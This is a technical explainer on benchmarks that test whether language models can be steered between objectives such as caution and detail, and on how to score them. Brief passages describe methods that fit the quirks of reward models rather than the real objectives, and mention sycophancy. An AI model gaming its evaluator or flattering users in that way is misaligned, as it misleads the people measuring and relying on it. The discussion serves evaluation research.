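# Trade-off steerable benchmarks: testing whether a model can be redirected between objectives at inference time

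## What it means to redirect a model between objectives

A trade-off steerable benchmark tests how well one AI model can switch between several balances of goals on request, without further training. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Position*, a paper on building AI systems for people with differing values. Their test case was the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

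Someone with a sprained ankle who already takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot about ibuprofen. One good answer emphasizes caution. It explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of those tablets less effective, and advises speaking to a pharmacist before taking any. Another good answer prioritizes practical detail. It mentions the same risk in a sentence, then gives the usual dose, how many days to take it, an alternative painkiller and the symptoms that mean the person should stop. A public helpline might want the first kind of answer, and a hospital pharmacist might want the second.

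Two different answers are not enough to show that the model changed as requested. A benchmark would have to record which answer the user requested and score both answers separately for caution and detail, since a single overall score would hide the change. It would also need the answer the model gives when nobody requests anything, because a model that was already cautious has not been redirected. The benchmark would have to check qualities that nobody asked to change as well. A "cautious" answer that simply refuses to help is worse, and a detailed one that omits the blood pressure warning may be dangerous. Finally, the benchmark would have to cover many questions, since a single pair of answers can differ by chance.

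Ordinary users already have controls of this sort. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported in December 2025 that ChatGPT has settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use, each of which can be set to "more", "less" or a default. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows how a request for job interview tips is answered at both ends of each setting. Its description of "less warm" includes the condition "Keep the same response length and completeness", so reducing warmth should leave those two properties unchanged. The page offers sample answers but no measurements, so a reader cannot tell how often ChatGPT meets this condition.

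### Objectives, trade-offs and the Pareto front

An objective is a quality of the model's output that testers score separately and want to increase. The ibuprofen case has two, caution and practical detail. A setting is one configuration of whatever steers the model, such as a particular prompt. Suppose testers ask a model a few hundred medical questions, first without steering and then at each of three settings, and average the scores out of 10. The numbers here are invented.

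| Setting | Caution | Detail | Total at (0.8, 0.2) | Total at (0.5, 0.5) | Total at (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A: "be as careful as you can" | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| B: "be careful and practical" | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| C: "be as practical as you can" | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

The last three columns come from a trade-off function, a rule that combines several objective scores into one number. The rule here is a weighted sum. The weight vector (0.8, 0.2), which many papers call a "preference vector", means caution counts four times as much as detail, so setting A scores 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. Other rules are possible. For example, a hospital might require a caution score of at least 6 and then want as much detail as possible. The effect of the weights also depends on the scale of each score. If detail ran from 0 to 100 and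 caution from 0 to 10, equal weights would in practice favour detail.

Settings A, B and C form a Pareto front, the set of results that nobody can improve on one objective without losing on another. Going from B to C gains three points of detail and loses four of caution. The unsteered model is off the front because B beats it on both objectives. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) states the goal of this line of research as a model that can reach any preferred balance along the front at inference time.

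The same table shows why someone would want such a model. Suppose half the users weight the objectives at (0.8, 0.2) and half at (0.2, 0.8). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which setting B serves best. But under B the cautious half gets 6.8 instead of the 7.6 they would get from A, and the practical half gets 6.2 instead of the 7.8 they would get from C. Sorensen and colleagues make this criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings. They argue that it fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement between raters as noise. Real requests can involve more than two objectives. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, give the example of a question about investing in nuclear energy. An economist wants costs weighed against the speed of decarbonisation,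 an environmental justice advocate wants to know which communities will end up next to the plants, and an ethicist concerned with future generations wants a discussion of the waste.

Some pairs of objectives do not compete, though. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) counted how often two objectives rank answers differently in HelpSteer, a collection of responses with human ratings. Helpfulness and correctness gave different rankings for under 3 percent of the pairs of answers, compared with 77 percent for helpfulness and brevity. A control for trading helpfulness against correctness would therefore give users little real choice, and a benchmark built on those two objectives would be a poor test of steering.

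### One point or a range of points

An ordinary benchmark tests a model without asking it to change how it balances objectives. It may report a single score or, like the multi-objective benchmarks that Sorensen and colleagues also describe, a separate score for each objective. With a trade-off steerable benchmark, testers ask the model for a series of different balances and record its scores on the objectives each time.

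Even tests designed for steering methods can be limited to one operating point. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests several methods and models under stress, but only at a single fixed operating point chosen to resemble real deployment. Its stated limitations include not testing a range of steering strengths.

Testing a model at only one setting can hide poor steering, as experiments in *MATO* (2026) show. *MATO*, which introduced a method for steering during text generation, tested six balances between helpfulness and humour, moving from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2. Methods that relied on training gave results spread smoothly along the front. Two methods without training, one of which simply wrote the weights into the prompt, scored well, but their results were so badly spread that users asking for different balances would not reliably have got them. Because *MATO* proposes a competing method, an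 independent repeat would be useful.

### Four ways to steer at inference time

Inference time is when a finished model is answering people, as opposed to when developers are training it. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM software toolkit that sorts steering methods by whether they act on the prompt, the model's parameters, its internal state, or the process that turns its calculations into text. "Steering" covers all four here, though some authors use the word only for responding to a stated preference or only for tampering with the internal state.

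**Prompts.** The user or developer writes an instruction or adds a few examples of the desired kind of answer. This needs no preparation and only ordinary chat access to the model. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), an explicit instruction to GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max raised the named value to first place in all 20 combinations of model and value, even for power and hedonism, which had started out low. This shows that a prompt can move a model to one end of the range, but not whether it can move the model partway. Pan and colleagues point out that a weight vector such as (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) has no natural wording as an instruction. A developer can get round this by training a model beforehand to respond to stated weights, as in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, but prompts give only rough control over an ordinary model.

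**Trained parameters.** A model's parameters are the numbers set during training. They are also called weights, but are unrelated to the weight vector. Developers can train several variants in advance, each for a different balance, and then pick one or blend two when a request comes in. The variants take little storage if each is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters on top of a shared model. Tsoi and Dönmez kept variants at six objective weights between 0 and 1, and handled requests in between with either the nearest variant or a mixture of the two neighbours. *PARM* (2025) lists two earlier methods, Rewarded Soups and CLP, that merge models according to the user's weight vector. Blending allows continuous adjustment instead of fixed steps, but the blend itself has not been trained, so an equal mixture may not behave like a model trained for the halfway balance.

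**Token choice during decoding.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each candidate. Steering can change those probabilities without changing the model. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes the 50 leading candidates at each step and shifts probability towards those that score well on the objectives. The user's weight vector limits how much each objective can shift the probabilities. The weights can be any non-negative numbers, so the user can adjust the trade-off continuously. This method takes more preparation than prompting because it requires access to the token probabilities and, for each objective, a scoring model that can rate unfinished text. Running several scoring models at every token also slows generation. *PARM* reduces this slowdown by using one scoring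 model that takes the weight vector as an input.

**Activations** are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can multiply a fixed direction, called a control vector, by a number called the steering strength and add the result to the activations. They need access to the model's internals and, usually, pairs of contrasting texts from which to derive the vector. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) pairs a response that strongly expresses a value with one that does not, and uses the same pairs to train adapters. The steering strength can be any number, including a negative one. Miehling and colleagues use −10 to steer a model away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes.

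Adjusting a continuous control does not always change a model's behavior evenly. Miehling and colleagues also varied the strength of a related method, which makes a small model pay more attention to the instructions in its prompt. Past a strength of about 10 to 15, answer quality kept falling and the model also followed the instructions less well, even though the method was meant to improve this. Doubling the strength may therefore give users less of what they requested, so testers have to measure the effect of each setting.

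### What to compare the steered model with

For each balance of objectives, the steered model is the model at the setting meant for that balance. In the table, that is A for the cautious weights, B for the equal weights and C for the practical weights, and the three totals add up to 21.9. This sum means little alone, but testers can compare it with three fixed-objective baselines, which are models that do not change with the request.

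The unsteered model's scores add up to 15. A higher total shows that steering had some useful effect, and Pan and colleagues judge their steered answers against this baseline. But a tester could use setting B for every user and reach 19.5, even though the model never responds to what each user wants. If the unsteered model is the only comparison, a prompt that generally improves answers will look like successful steering.

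The steered model is therefore compared with the best fixed setting, the one that does best on average over all the balances tested, which here is B. The steered model scores 21.9 against B's 19.5, and the difference is the gain from changing settings. If there is no difference, users lose nothing on average by leaving the dial at B.

A specialist is a model that developers have trained directly for one balance. Suppose one trained for (0.2, 0.8) scores 2 for caution and 10 for detail, a weighted total of 8.4, where setting C reaches 7.8. The difference is how much performance is lost by using one adjustable model instead of a purpose-built one. Tsoi and Dönmez made this comparison by training a separate model at each of five target weights. This baseline takes the most resources to produce, and a steered model can still score higher than a specialist if the specialist's training goes badly.

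### Reward models and judges

People can assign scores like setting A's 9 for caution, but scoring 400 questions at six settings on two objectives takes 4,800 ratings. Most experiments in this field use other models to do the scoring.

A reward model is trained on ratings or comparisons of answers, made by people or another AI system, to give new answers a numerical score. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, and researchers reuse them for measurement, often with one per objective. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model given written instructions to score an answer or choose between two. Pan and colleagues had their judges choose between a steered and an unsteered answer to the same question, picking the one that put more emphasis on a given value, because scores for single answers were too coarse to detect the change. The resulting win rate, where 50 percent means no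 movement, shows which way the emphasis shifted but doesn't measure the quality of the answer.

Chen and colleagues' safety experiment used the same two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, to supply the initial rewards and to score the final answers. A method that steers text towards what a reward model rates highly will tend to score well with that model, even where its ratings are wrong. Scores from a model that had no part in the steering would be stronger evidence.

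Reward model scores can also depend on features of the text unrelated to the objective. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by GPT-4, to balance helpfulness against truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following. At every weight, the trained models scored lower on the second objective than the original model. Part of this apparent trade-off came from the way the models generated text. Their answers had grown very long, up to about 970 words, and in some of the models more than 95 percent of answers repeated the same run of four or more words. When the researchers generated new answers from the same models with repetition suppressed, the length fell by more than half and the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Tsoi and Dönmez could not tell whether the new answers were better or the reward model just gives repetitive text lower scores,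 and they say settling this would require an independent evaluator.

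## The 2024 proposal and how to score it against fixed models

Reward models and judges give testers a table of scores, with one row for each setting. To decide from that table whether a model is steerable, testers need a definition of "steerable" and a way to combine the scores. Sorensen and colleagues proposed both in a short section of their 2024 paper.

### The definition and its loophole

They start from a multi-objective benchmark, where all the models on the Pareto front share the top of the leaderboard. A trade-off steerable benchmark adds a set F of trade-off functions, which Sorensen and colleagues call "commensurating functions". F could contain several weighted sums, or functions that each pick out a single objective. M_f stands for the steered model, meaning model M at the setting meant for the function f. The model is steerable to F if, for every f in F,

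f(M_f) ≥ f(M_g) for every function g in F.

When testers score with f, the setting meant for f must do at least as well as the settings meant for the other functions. The invented scores for the medical questions meet this condition, since settings A, B and C each have the highest total at the weights they are meant for.

The benchmark should then measure how well the model can maximise the objectives and how well it steers to the functions in F. The suggested score, the sum of f(M_f) over all the functions f in F, covers both. Sorensen and colleagues offered this as one possible implementation. The first attempts to build such a benchmark came later and include *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which adapted two existing datasets.

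A model that gives the same answers at every setting meets the "at least as well" condition for any F, because f(M_f) and f(M_g) are equal. Replacing ≥ with > would exclude such models but create two other problems. One setting may be best for weight vectors as close as (0.5, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.55), and a model that correctly used it for both would fail. A model whose scores moved by a thousandth of a point in the right direction would pass, although a difference that small can easily arise by chance.

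The condition also compares a model only with itself, so a model can do badly at every setting and still qualify, as long as each setting does better than the others on its own function. Testers therefore need to know how much a model gains by changing settings and how its results compare with those of other models.

### Two models with the same total

The sum does give a size, but it mixes general ability with steerability. Take two objectives scored from 0 to 1, and let F contain three functions: objective 1 alone, objective 2 alone, and the mean of the two. Model A is fixed and scores (0.8, 0.8). Model B has three settings, which score (0.9, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.6). The last column of the table shows B with a fault that swaps its first two settings, so a user who asks for objective 1 gets objective 2 and vice versa.

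| Trade-off function | A | B | B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Objective 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Mean of the two | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Sum** | **2.4** | **2.4** | **1.2** |
| **Hypervolume from (0, 0)** | **0.64** | **0.54** | **0.54** |

A and B tie at 2.4, though A never responds to a request and B always does. Sorensen and colleagues write that maximising the sum requires a model both to raise its scores and to match each setting to its function. That may be true of the best possible model, but among ordinary models, high scores everywhere can make up for a complete lack of steering, so the total does not show whether a model can be steered. The sum does detect the swap, which halves B's total but leaves the hypervolume in the bottom row unchanged.

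### Hypervolume

Sorensen and colleagues mention two related measures, hypervolume and expected utility, both older than today's large language models. Hypervolume comes from multi-objective optimisation, the search for designs that do well on several criteria at once. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) credits Zitzler and Thiele with introducing it to that field. With two objectives, testers choose a reference point, draw a rectangle from it to each result, and measure the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. For A this is a single square, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For B the three rectangles form a staircase with steps of 0.3 × 0.9, 0.3 × 0.6 and 0.3 × 0.3, which add up to 0.54. With three objectives the measure is a volume, and it extends to any number of objectives.

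Hypervolume suits the problem it came from. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), the survey that Sorensen and colleagues cite, describes a decision-maker who has stated no preferences and receives a set of good designs to choose from. Hypervolume summarises in one number how close the set lies to the Pareto front and how widely and evenly it spreads. If one set dominates another, its hypervolume is always higher, which no other common measure of this kind guarantees. The decision-maker picks a design after seeing the scores, so hypervolume doesn't need to track which request produced which design. It therefore cannot detect the swap in B, which matters to someone using a steerable model, who makes the request first and gets one answer.

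The choice of reference point can also decide the winner. From (0, 0), A beats B by 0.64 to 0.54. From (−1, −1), which would be a natural choice for reward models that give negative scores, B beats A by 3.34 to 3.24. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar example, with lower scores being better, in which one set leads by 44 to 40 from the reference point (11, 9) and trails by 48 to 49 from (10, 11). A common remedy, used in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), is to set the reference point for each objective a tenth of the range below the lowest value among the undominated results. For A and B together that gives (0.24, 0.24), and A leads by 0.31 to 0.17. This rule stops people from picking a convenient point, but a new competitor with a more extreme result can still move the point and change everyone's scores.

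*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends against hypervolume for a different reason: its size has no meaning for a user. In one example, a program learned to run a dam, balancing flood risk against water supply. At one point in training, the expected benefit to users almost doubled while hypervolume rose by only 30 percent. The guide also points out that hypervolume gives credit for results that nobody with a weighted-sum preference would choose. If B's middle setting scored (0.55, 0.55), it would add about 0.06 to B's hypervolume, but at every pair of weights, one of the two extreme settings would give a higher total.

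### Expected utility

The expected utility metric comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. When there are several kinds of reward, a developer may not know in advance how a user will weigh them, so the program learns a set of policies, or ways of acting, for the user to choose from. In *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015) argued for judging these sets by their value to users. Their metric draws a user's trade-off function at random, finds the policy with the highest utility for that user, and averages that utility over many draws. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the metric as similar to the "R-metrics", an older family of measures in multi-objective optimisation.

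If the three functions in F are equally likely, A has an expected utility of 0.8 and so does B, since (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. The swapped B also gets 0.8, because the metric uses the best available setting for each function, so the fault doesn't lower the score.

Some later work drops this ideal choice and scores whatever the system produces for a given weight vector. *BEAVER* (2025) defines expected utility this way, as does *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which averages over 101 evenly spaced weight vectors. Under this definition, the swapped B falls to 0.4. This score is Sorensen's sum divided by the number of functions, so it shares the sum's weakness that A and B tie.

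Studies of language models usually call the same average the "mean inner product" and report it alongside hypervolume, as *UniARM* (2026) does. The two measures can disagree sharply. *PARM* compared four methods of balancing helpfulness against harmlessness at 11 weight vectors. GenARM, which guides the text with a separate scoring model for each objective, came second on hypervolume with 99.34, against 113.38 for the method that *PARM* introduced. But it came last on mean inner product with 0.80, while the other three methods scored between 1.40 and 2.59. A set of results can therefore enclose a large area and still match individual requests poorly. *PARM* attributes the mismatch to training the scoring models separately. These two scores alone cannot confirm that, because GenARM may have produced good results for the wrong weights, as the swapped B does, or some poor results that hypervolume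 leaves out. The second effect occurred in the offline reinforcement learning study, where results that were worse on every objective than some other result lowered expected utility but did not affect hypervolume.

*UniARM* describes the mean inner product as a measure of how consistently the output matches the weight vector. Model A is a counterexample because it produces the same output for every weight vector yet ties with B.

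### Steering gain and specialist gap

Two subtractions separate what the sum mixes. Both names are this reference's own.

**Steering gain** is the steered model's total minus the total of its best fixed setting. Each of B's three settings totals 1.8 when used for every request. The first, for example, scores 0.9 on objective 1, 0.3 on objective 2 and 0.6 on the mean. B reaches 2.4 by changing settings, so its steering gain is 0.6. A has only one setting, so its gain is 0. For the swapped B, the gain is 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6, so users would be better off leaving the control at one setting.

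The **specialist gap** is the specialists' total score minus the steered model's total score. If the specialists score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.85, for a total of 2.75, A and B each have a gap of 0.35 and the swapped B has a gap of 1.55.

| | A | B | B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the best fixed setting | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Steering gain | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Total of the steered model | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
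| Specialist gap | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.55 |

The first two rows add up to the third, so steering gain splits the sum into a part that a fixed setting could supply and a part that comes from changing settings. It also fits Sorensen's original condition. If a model meets that condition, its setting for each function does at least as well on that function as any of its other settings, so the total cannot be lower than that of any one setting used throughout. A negative gain therefore proves that the model fails the condition, but a positive gain does not prove that the model meets it, because large gains on some functions can outweigh a loss on another. This holds only for the settings meant for functions in F. Testers should also include the unsteered model as a candidate for best fixed setting, and then even a model that meets the condition can have a negative gain if steering of any kind makes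 its answers worse.

Steering gain can mislead on its own, so a fair report also gives the total. For example, a third model with settings at (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5) is worse than B at each matching setting on at least one objective and better on none. Its total is 2.3 and its best fixed setting reaches 1.5, so its steering gain is 0.8, compared with B's 0.6. The gain is higher because the model is less useful to anyone who leaves it at one setting. Similarly, B's control is worth 0.6 to someone who already has B, but someone choosing between A and B for these three functions has no reason to prefer either.

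Two other metrics in the literature are closer to the specialist gap. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measures regret, the best achievable weighted total for a weight vector minus the total the system achieved. Raw totals at different weights are hard to compare because some weight vectors allow higher totals than others, but a perfect system has a regret of 0 at all of them. Zintgraf and colleagues' second metric, maximal utility loss, is the largest such shortfall for any user. The specialist gap adds up the shortfalls and uses trained specialists as the reference, since the best achievable total is unknown. This makes the gap measurable, but a badly trained specialist can make it negative. Measured gaps vary with the method. For instance, Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that merging models covers many balances efficiently but loses some fidelity.

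*The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) describes competitions that used a similar pair of baselines. Programs had to pick the best algorithm for each problem, and the organisers measured how much of the gap between the best single algorithm overall and a perfect chooser each program closed. For B, the corresponding gap is 2.75 − 1.8 = 0.95, and steering closes 0.6 of it, or 63 percent. This ratio is convenient when tests differ in difficulty, but it should be reported with the total, because A closes 0 percent of its own gap and serves users just as well as B.

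All these figures come from samples of answers, so choosing settings and scoring them on the same questions distorts the results. The best of 20 fixed settings will look better than it is, because it came first partly by luck, and this makes the steering gain look too small. Choosing the steered settings on the test questions makes the gain look too large. The practical guide warns of this problem in reinforcement learning and recommends a separate, thorough evaluation of each policy before anyone picks one. For a language model, testers could choose the settings on half of the questions and score them on the other half.

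### Units of measurement and the choice of F

Rescaling one score can turn a steering gain into a loss. If objective 2 ran from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, B's answers would be the same, but its setting for the mean would score (0.6, 6), which averages 3.3, while its setting for objective 2 would score (0.3, 9), which averages 4.65. B would no longer meet the definition of a steerable model. Its total would be 13.2, but leaving it at the objective 2 setting for everyone would give 13.95, so the steering gain would drop from 0.6 to −0.75. Rescaling doesn't affect a comparison of hypervolumes from (0, 0), because it multiplies both models' areas by ten.

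Moving the zero point is less harmful. With weighted sums, adding a constant to an objective raises every setting's score by the same amount, so steering gain and specialist gap stay the same, but percentage improvements change. *PARM* reports a 223.8 percent improvement over GenARM in mean inner product, from 0.80 to 2.59. If both reward models gave every answer one point more, the figures would be 1.80 and 3.59, and the improvement would shrink to 99 percent even though the answers were the same. The difference would still be 1.79, so it is safer to quote.

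Testers can avoid most of this by fixing the scales in advance, for example by setting 0 and 1 at the lowest and highest average scores in a published collection of older models. Taking the range from the models under test would bring back the problem with new competitors. Testers could also use ranks, although pure ranks count a narrow win the same as a wide one. During training, *Which Preferences to Train On?* converts each reward to approximately its rank within a batch when choosing which weight vectors to train on more, so that objectives with large reward values don't dominate the choice.

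The choice of F matters as much as the units. If F contains only the two single objectives, B beats A by 1.8 to 1.6. If it contains 11 weighted sums of them, with weights in steps of 0.1, and B uses its best setting for each, A wins by 8.8 to 8.4. B is better only for users who give one objective more than five-sixths of the weight. The right choice of F depends on what users will request, and averaging over F amounts to guessing how common each request will be.

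Sorensen and colleagues add that the benchmark needs to include the kinds of functions people will want at test time. Weighted sums are the usual choice, but the hospital in the earlier example set a minimum for caution instead. If a user requires at least 0.7 on objective 1 and then as much of objective 2 as possible, A scores 0.8 on objective 2. B scores only 0.3 because its first setting is the only one that meets the minimum. A test using only weighted sums would not show this difference.

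### Averages, worst cases and requests nobody tuned for

A and B have the same specialist gap, but it is spread differently across the three functions. A falls short of the specialists by 0.15, 0.15 and 0.05, and B by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25. Anyone who cares about the average user will be indifferent between them, but anyone who wants to limit the harm to the worst-served user will choose A.

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) discusses the same choice between the maximum loss and the expected loss. A worst-case measure gives a guarantee without assumptions about which requests are common, but it doesn't show how most users fare, and one odd function in F can determine the whole result. An average depends on such assumptions and can hide a poor result on one function. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports both kinds of measure. It uses the mean inner product for the average, and the lowest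 weighted total at any weight vector for the worst case, along with a "preference gap" that also concerns the worst-served weighting. Listing the result for each function would let readers apply either standard, and would take little space with three or even 11 functions.

A fair test should also include requests that the developers did not use when tuning. Otherwise a developer could find a good prompt for each of the 11 weight vectors by trial and error and store them in a list. The total score would be high, but a user who asked for a balance between two entries might get something unrelated. This is compatible with the advice to include the right kind of functions, because developers can know that the test uses weighted sums without knowing the particular weights.

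Some evidence suggests that methods that otherwise look alike can differ on unfamiliar requests. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* compared its method with a rival, PEDA, in tests that included simulated robots. For weight vectors outside the training data, most of its method's results stayed close to the Pareto front, unlike PEDA's.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* went further and tested a model on a pair of objectives held out of training. It trained the model to follow weights in the prompt for one pair, then changed only the prompt to test it on the other. The trained model's results covered most of a front, while the original model's results with the same prompts spanned a range four to five times smaller. The trained model had apparently learned something general about following weights. However, both pairs came from the same three objectives (harmlessness,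 helpfulness and humour), and a wide range alone does not show that each request got the right balance.

The same experimenters also rescored each method's existing answers with reward models that had played no part in training. Their own method still scored highest. Rewards-in-Context, a method that writes target scores into the prompt, did well with the original reward models but collapsed with the new ones. They infer that it had fitted the quirks of particular reward models instead of the objectives, a flaw that no choice of weights in F would have revealed.

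### Values that share no common scale

Every trade-off function assumes that its objectives can be put on one scale. Sorensen and colleagues concede that many philosophers who believe in a plurality of values reject this, holding that some values are incommensurable and that nobody can trade them off by formula. They add that trade-off steerable benchmarks, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with that position.

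Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, starts from the idea that two incommensurable items "lack a common measure" and notes that philosophers have used the word for a jumble of loosely related ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* separates a weaker sense from a stronger one. In the weaker sense, people can rank two things but cannot say by how much one is better. Even this rules out weighted sums, which need amounts. In the stronger sense, people cannot rank the two things at all, because neither is better and they are not equally good.

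The main argument for the stronger sense uses small improvements. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If the two were equal in value, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, would make it better than the musical one. Many people find that it would not, so the careers were not equal to begin with.

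Under a weighted sum, any small improvement breaks a tie, which is the behaviour this argument rejects. With equal weights, B's settings at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6) tie at 0.6, and raising either score in the second setting by 0.01 makes it win. If objective 1 were honesty towards a dying patient and objective 2 were kindness, a doctor who could not choose between the two answers would be unlikely to change her mind over such a small difference.

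Some philosophers reply to Raz that one option is better and we merely lack the knowledge to tell which. Others, including John Broome, hold that "better than" is vague, like "bald", and has borderline cases. Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". These disagreements have limited importance for a benchmark. Even if comparison is merely vague, no single weight vector would be exactly right, and ranking models by a difference of 0.01 at one precise vector would be more precise than the values support.

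A weight vector can be treated as only an instruction. A user who asks for 70 percent caution makes no claim about the nature of value, and testers can check whether the model did as requested, as long as the user can express what they want as weights. But this does not justify the sum over F, which sets one user's loss against another's gain and so requires a common scale across people as well as across objectives. Sorensen and colleagues raise a similar worry about benchmarks that combine a jury's ratings, since the members might not be using the same scale.

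Testers can get much of the useful information without a common scale by comparing settings on one objective at a time. The encyclopedia entry makes a similar point about careers, noting that two may be incommensurable in the sense of purpose they give and still be easy to compare for financial stability. Testers can check whether objective 1 is highest when the user asks for objective 1, which is enough to catch the swapped B, since it scores 0.3 when it should score 0.9. They can also check whether one setting dominates another. A's (0.8, 0.8) beats B's (0.6, 0.6) on both objectives, so a user who wants a balance is better off with A however they weigh the two. Neither A's (0.8, 0.8) nor B's (0.9, 0.3) dominates the other, and the benchmark can leave that comparison open.

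Minimum requirements need no exchange rate either, because each one applies to a single objective. If people accept weights but not precise ones, testers can report the range of weights over which a result holds. For example, A beats B at every weight on objective 1 from 0.2 to 0.8. A hospital could use that result even if its staff would never agree on a weight within that range.

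## The first benchmarks built to the proposal: personas and moral values

The first attempt at a trade-off steerable benchmark used ranks, which avoid the need for a common scale. Plastic Labs, a company that builds AI systems to adapt to individual users, took its unfinished benchmark to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024 to ask other researchers for advice. The company wrote in *Evaluating Steerability in Large Language Models* (2024) that it believed the benchmark was the first of its kind. The benchmark steers models towards imaginary people rather than qualities such as caution or detail.

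### A hundred personas on each other's tests

The 100 personas come from five systems for classifying people: the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, the Enneagram, the Big Five traits, zodiac signs and tarot cards. Plastic Labs chose them because each is meant to cover the whole range of human personality, and they appear so often in training data that a label such as "ESTJ" (a Myers-Briggs type) is enough to make a model produce a character. Plastic Labs does not vouch for the scientific validity of any of them.

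OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote statements that each persona would agree or disagree with. An ESTJ, for example, would agree with a statement about wanting an efficient system for managing money and disagree with one about putting relationships ahead of deadlines. A second model, given the same persona, checked the statements and rejected 10 to 20 percent of them, and a similarity filter removed near-duplicates. The process repeated until every persona had 30 statements to agree with and 30 to disagree with, for a total of 6,000.

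To steer a model, the testers put a few of a persona's statements in the prompt (four, in the company's example) and told the model to role-play someone with those opinions. The model then had to predict whether the persona would agree with statements that were not in the prompt. It also took the other personas' tests. The results form a square matrix of accuracies, with a row for each steered model and a column for each test. Here is a small example with invented personas and scores.

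| Model steered to | Planner's test | Organiser's test | Dreamer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Organiser | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Dreamer | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

A row rank compares a steered model's accuracy on its own persona's test with its accuracy on the other tests. The model steered to the organiser scores 0.82 on its own test, which is higher than one of its two other scores (0.30 and 0.88), so its row rank is 50 percent. A column rank compares the accuracy of all the steered models on one test. On the organiser's test, the same model's 0.82 is higher than the other two models' scores (0.80 and 0.45), so its column rank is 100 percent. Plastic Labs calls the row rank "sensibility" or "sensitivity" and the column rank "specificity", and uses the average row rank as a model's overall steerability score.

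The company preferred rows because similar personas do well on each other's tests, which lowers their column ranks. In its own results, five personas concerned with efficiency and schedules formed such a cluster. The company argued that a well-steered model should still resemble its target more than any other persona.

But columns are closer to Sorensen's definition, which compares different settings on the same request. The small matrix shows how much row and column comparisons can differ. No setting scores higher than the organiser setting on the organiser's test, yet its row rank is only 50 percent because the planner's test is easier. On the planner's test, the organiser setting scores 0.88 and the planner setting 0.85, yet the planner setting gets a perfect row rank.

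Plastic Labs tested three models, all of which newer ones have since replaced. The comparison of rows and columns used 40 randomly chosen personas.

| Model | Average row rank (overall score) | Average column rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.2% | 85% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 89.9% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6% | 92% |

The order is the same either way, but the gap between first and last shrinks from 14 points to 7 when the ranks come from columns.

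### What the ranks leave out

A score of 80.2 percent sounds high partly because a model that ignores the prompt and gives the same answers in every row would still average 50 percent. The persona whose test suits those answers best would get a row rank of 100 percent, the one whose test suits them worst would get 0, and the others would fall evenly in between. Gemini 1.5 Flash got about 60 percent of the way from that baseline to a perfect score, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 89 percent.

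Because ranks don't reflect the size of a win, a model with an accuracy of 0.52 on its own persona's test and 0.51 on all the others would get a perfect row rank, even though it is barely better than chance. Steering gain can be calculated from accuracies, but not from the average ranks that Plastic Labs published. In the small matrix, the matched settings total 2.42 and the best fixed setting totals 2.00, so the steering gain is 0.42.

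Whether a persona is a trade-off function depends on how strictly one reads the term. If accuracy on each persona's test is an objective, then asking for the organiser selects one objective and ignores the rest, which Sorensen and colleagues allow. The row rank technically qualifies too, because it turns a whole row of accuracies into one number. But the organiser setting's rank could rise from 50 to 100 percent if the model did worse on the planner's test under that setting, which would not help a user who wanted the organiser. The benchmark tests 100 separate requests, and a user cannot ask for a balance between them, such as a person halfway between the planner and the dreamer.

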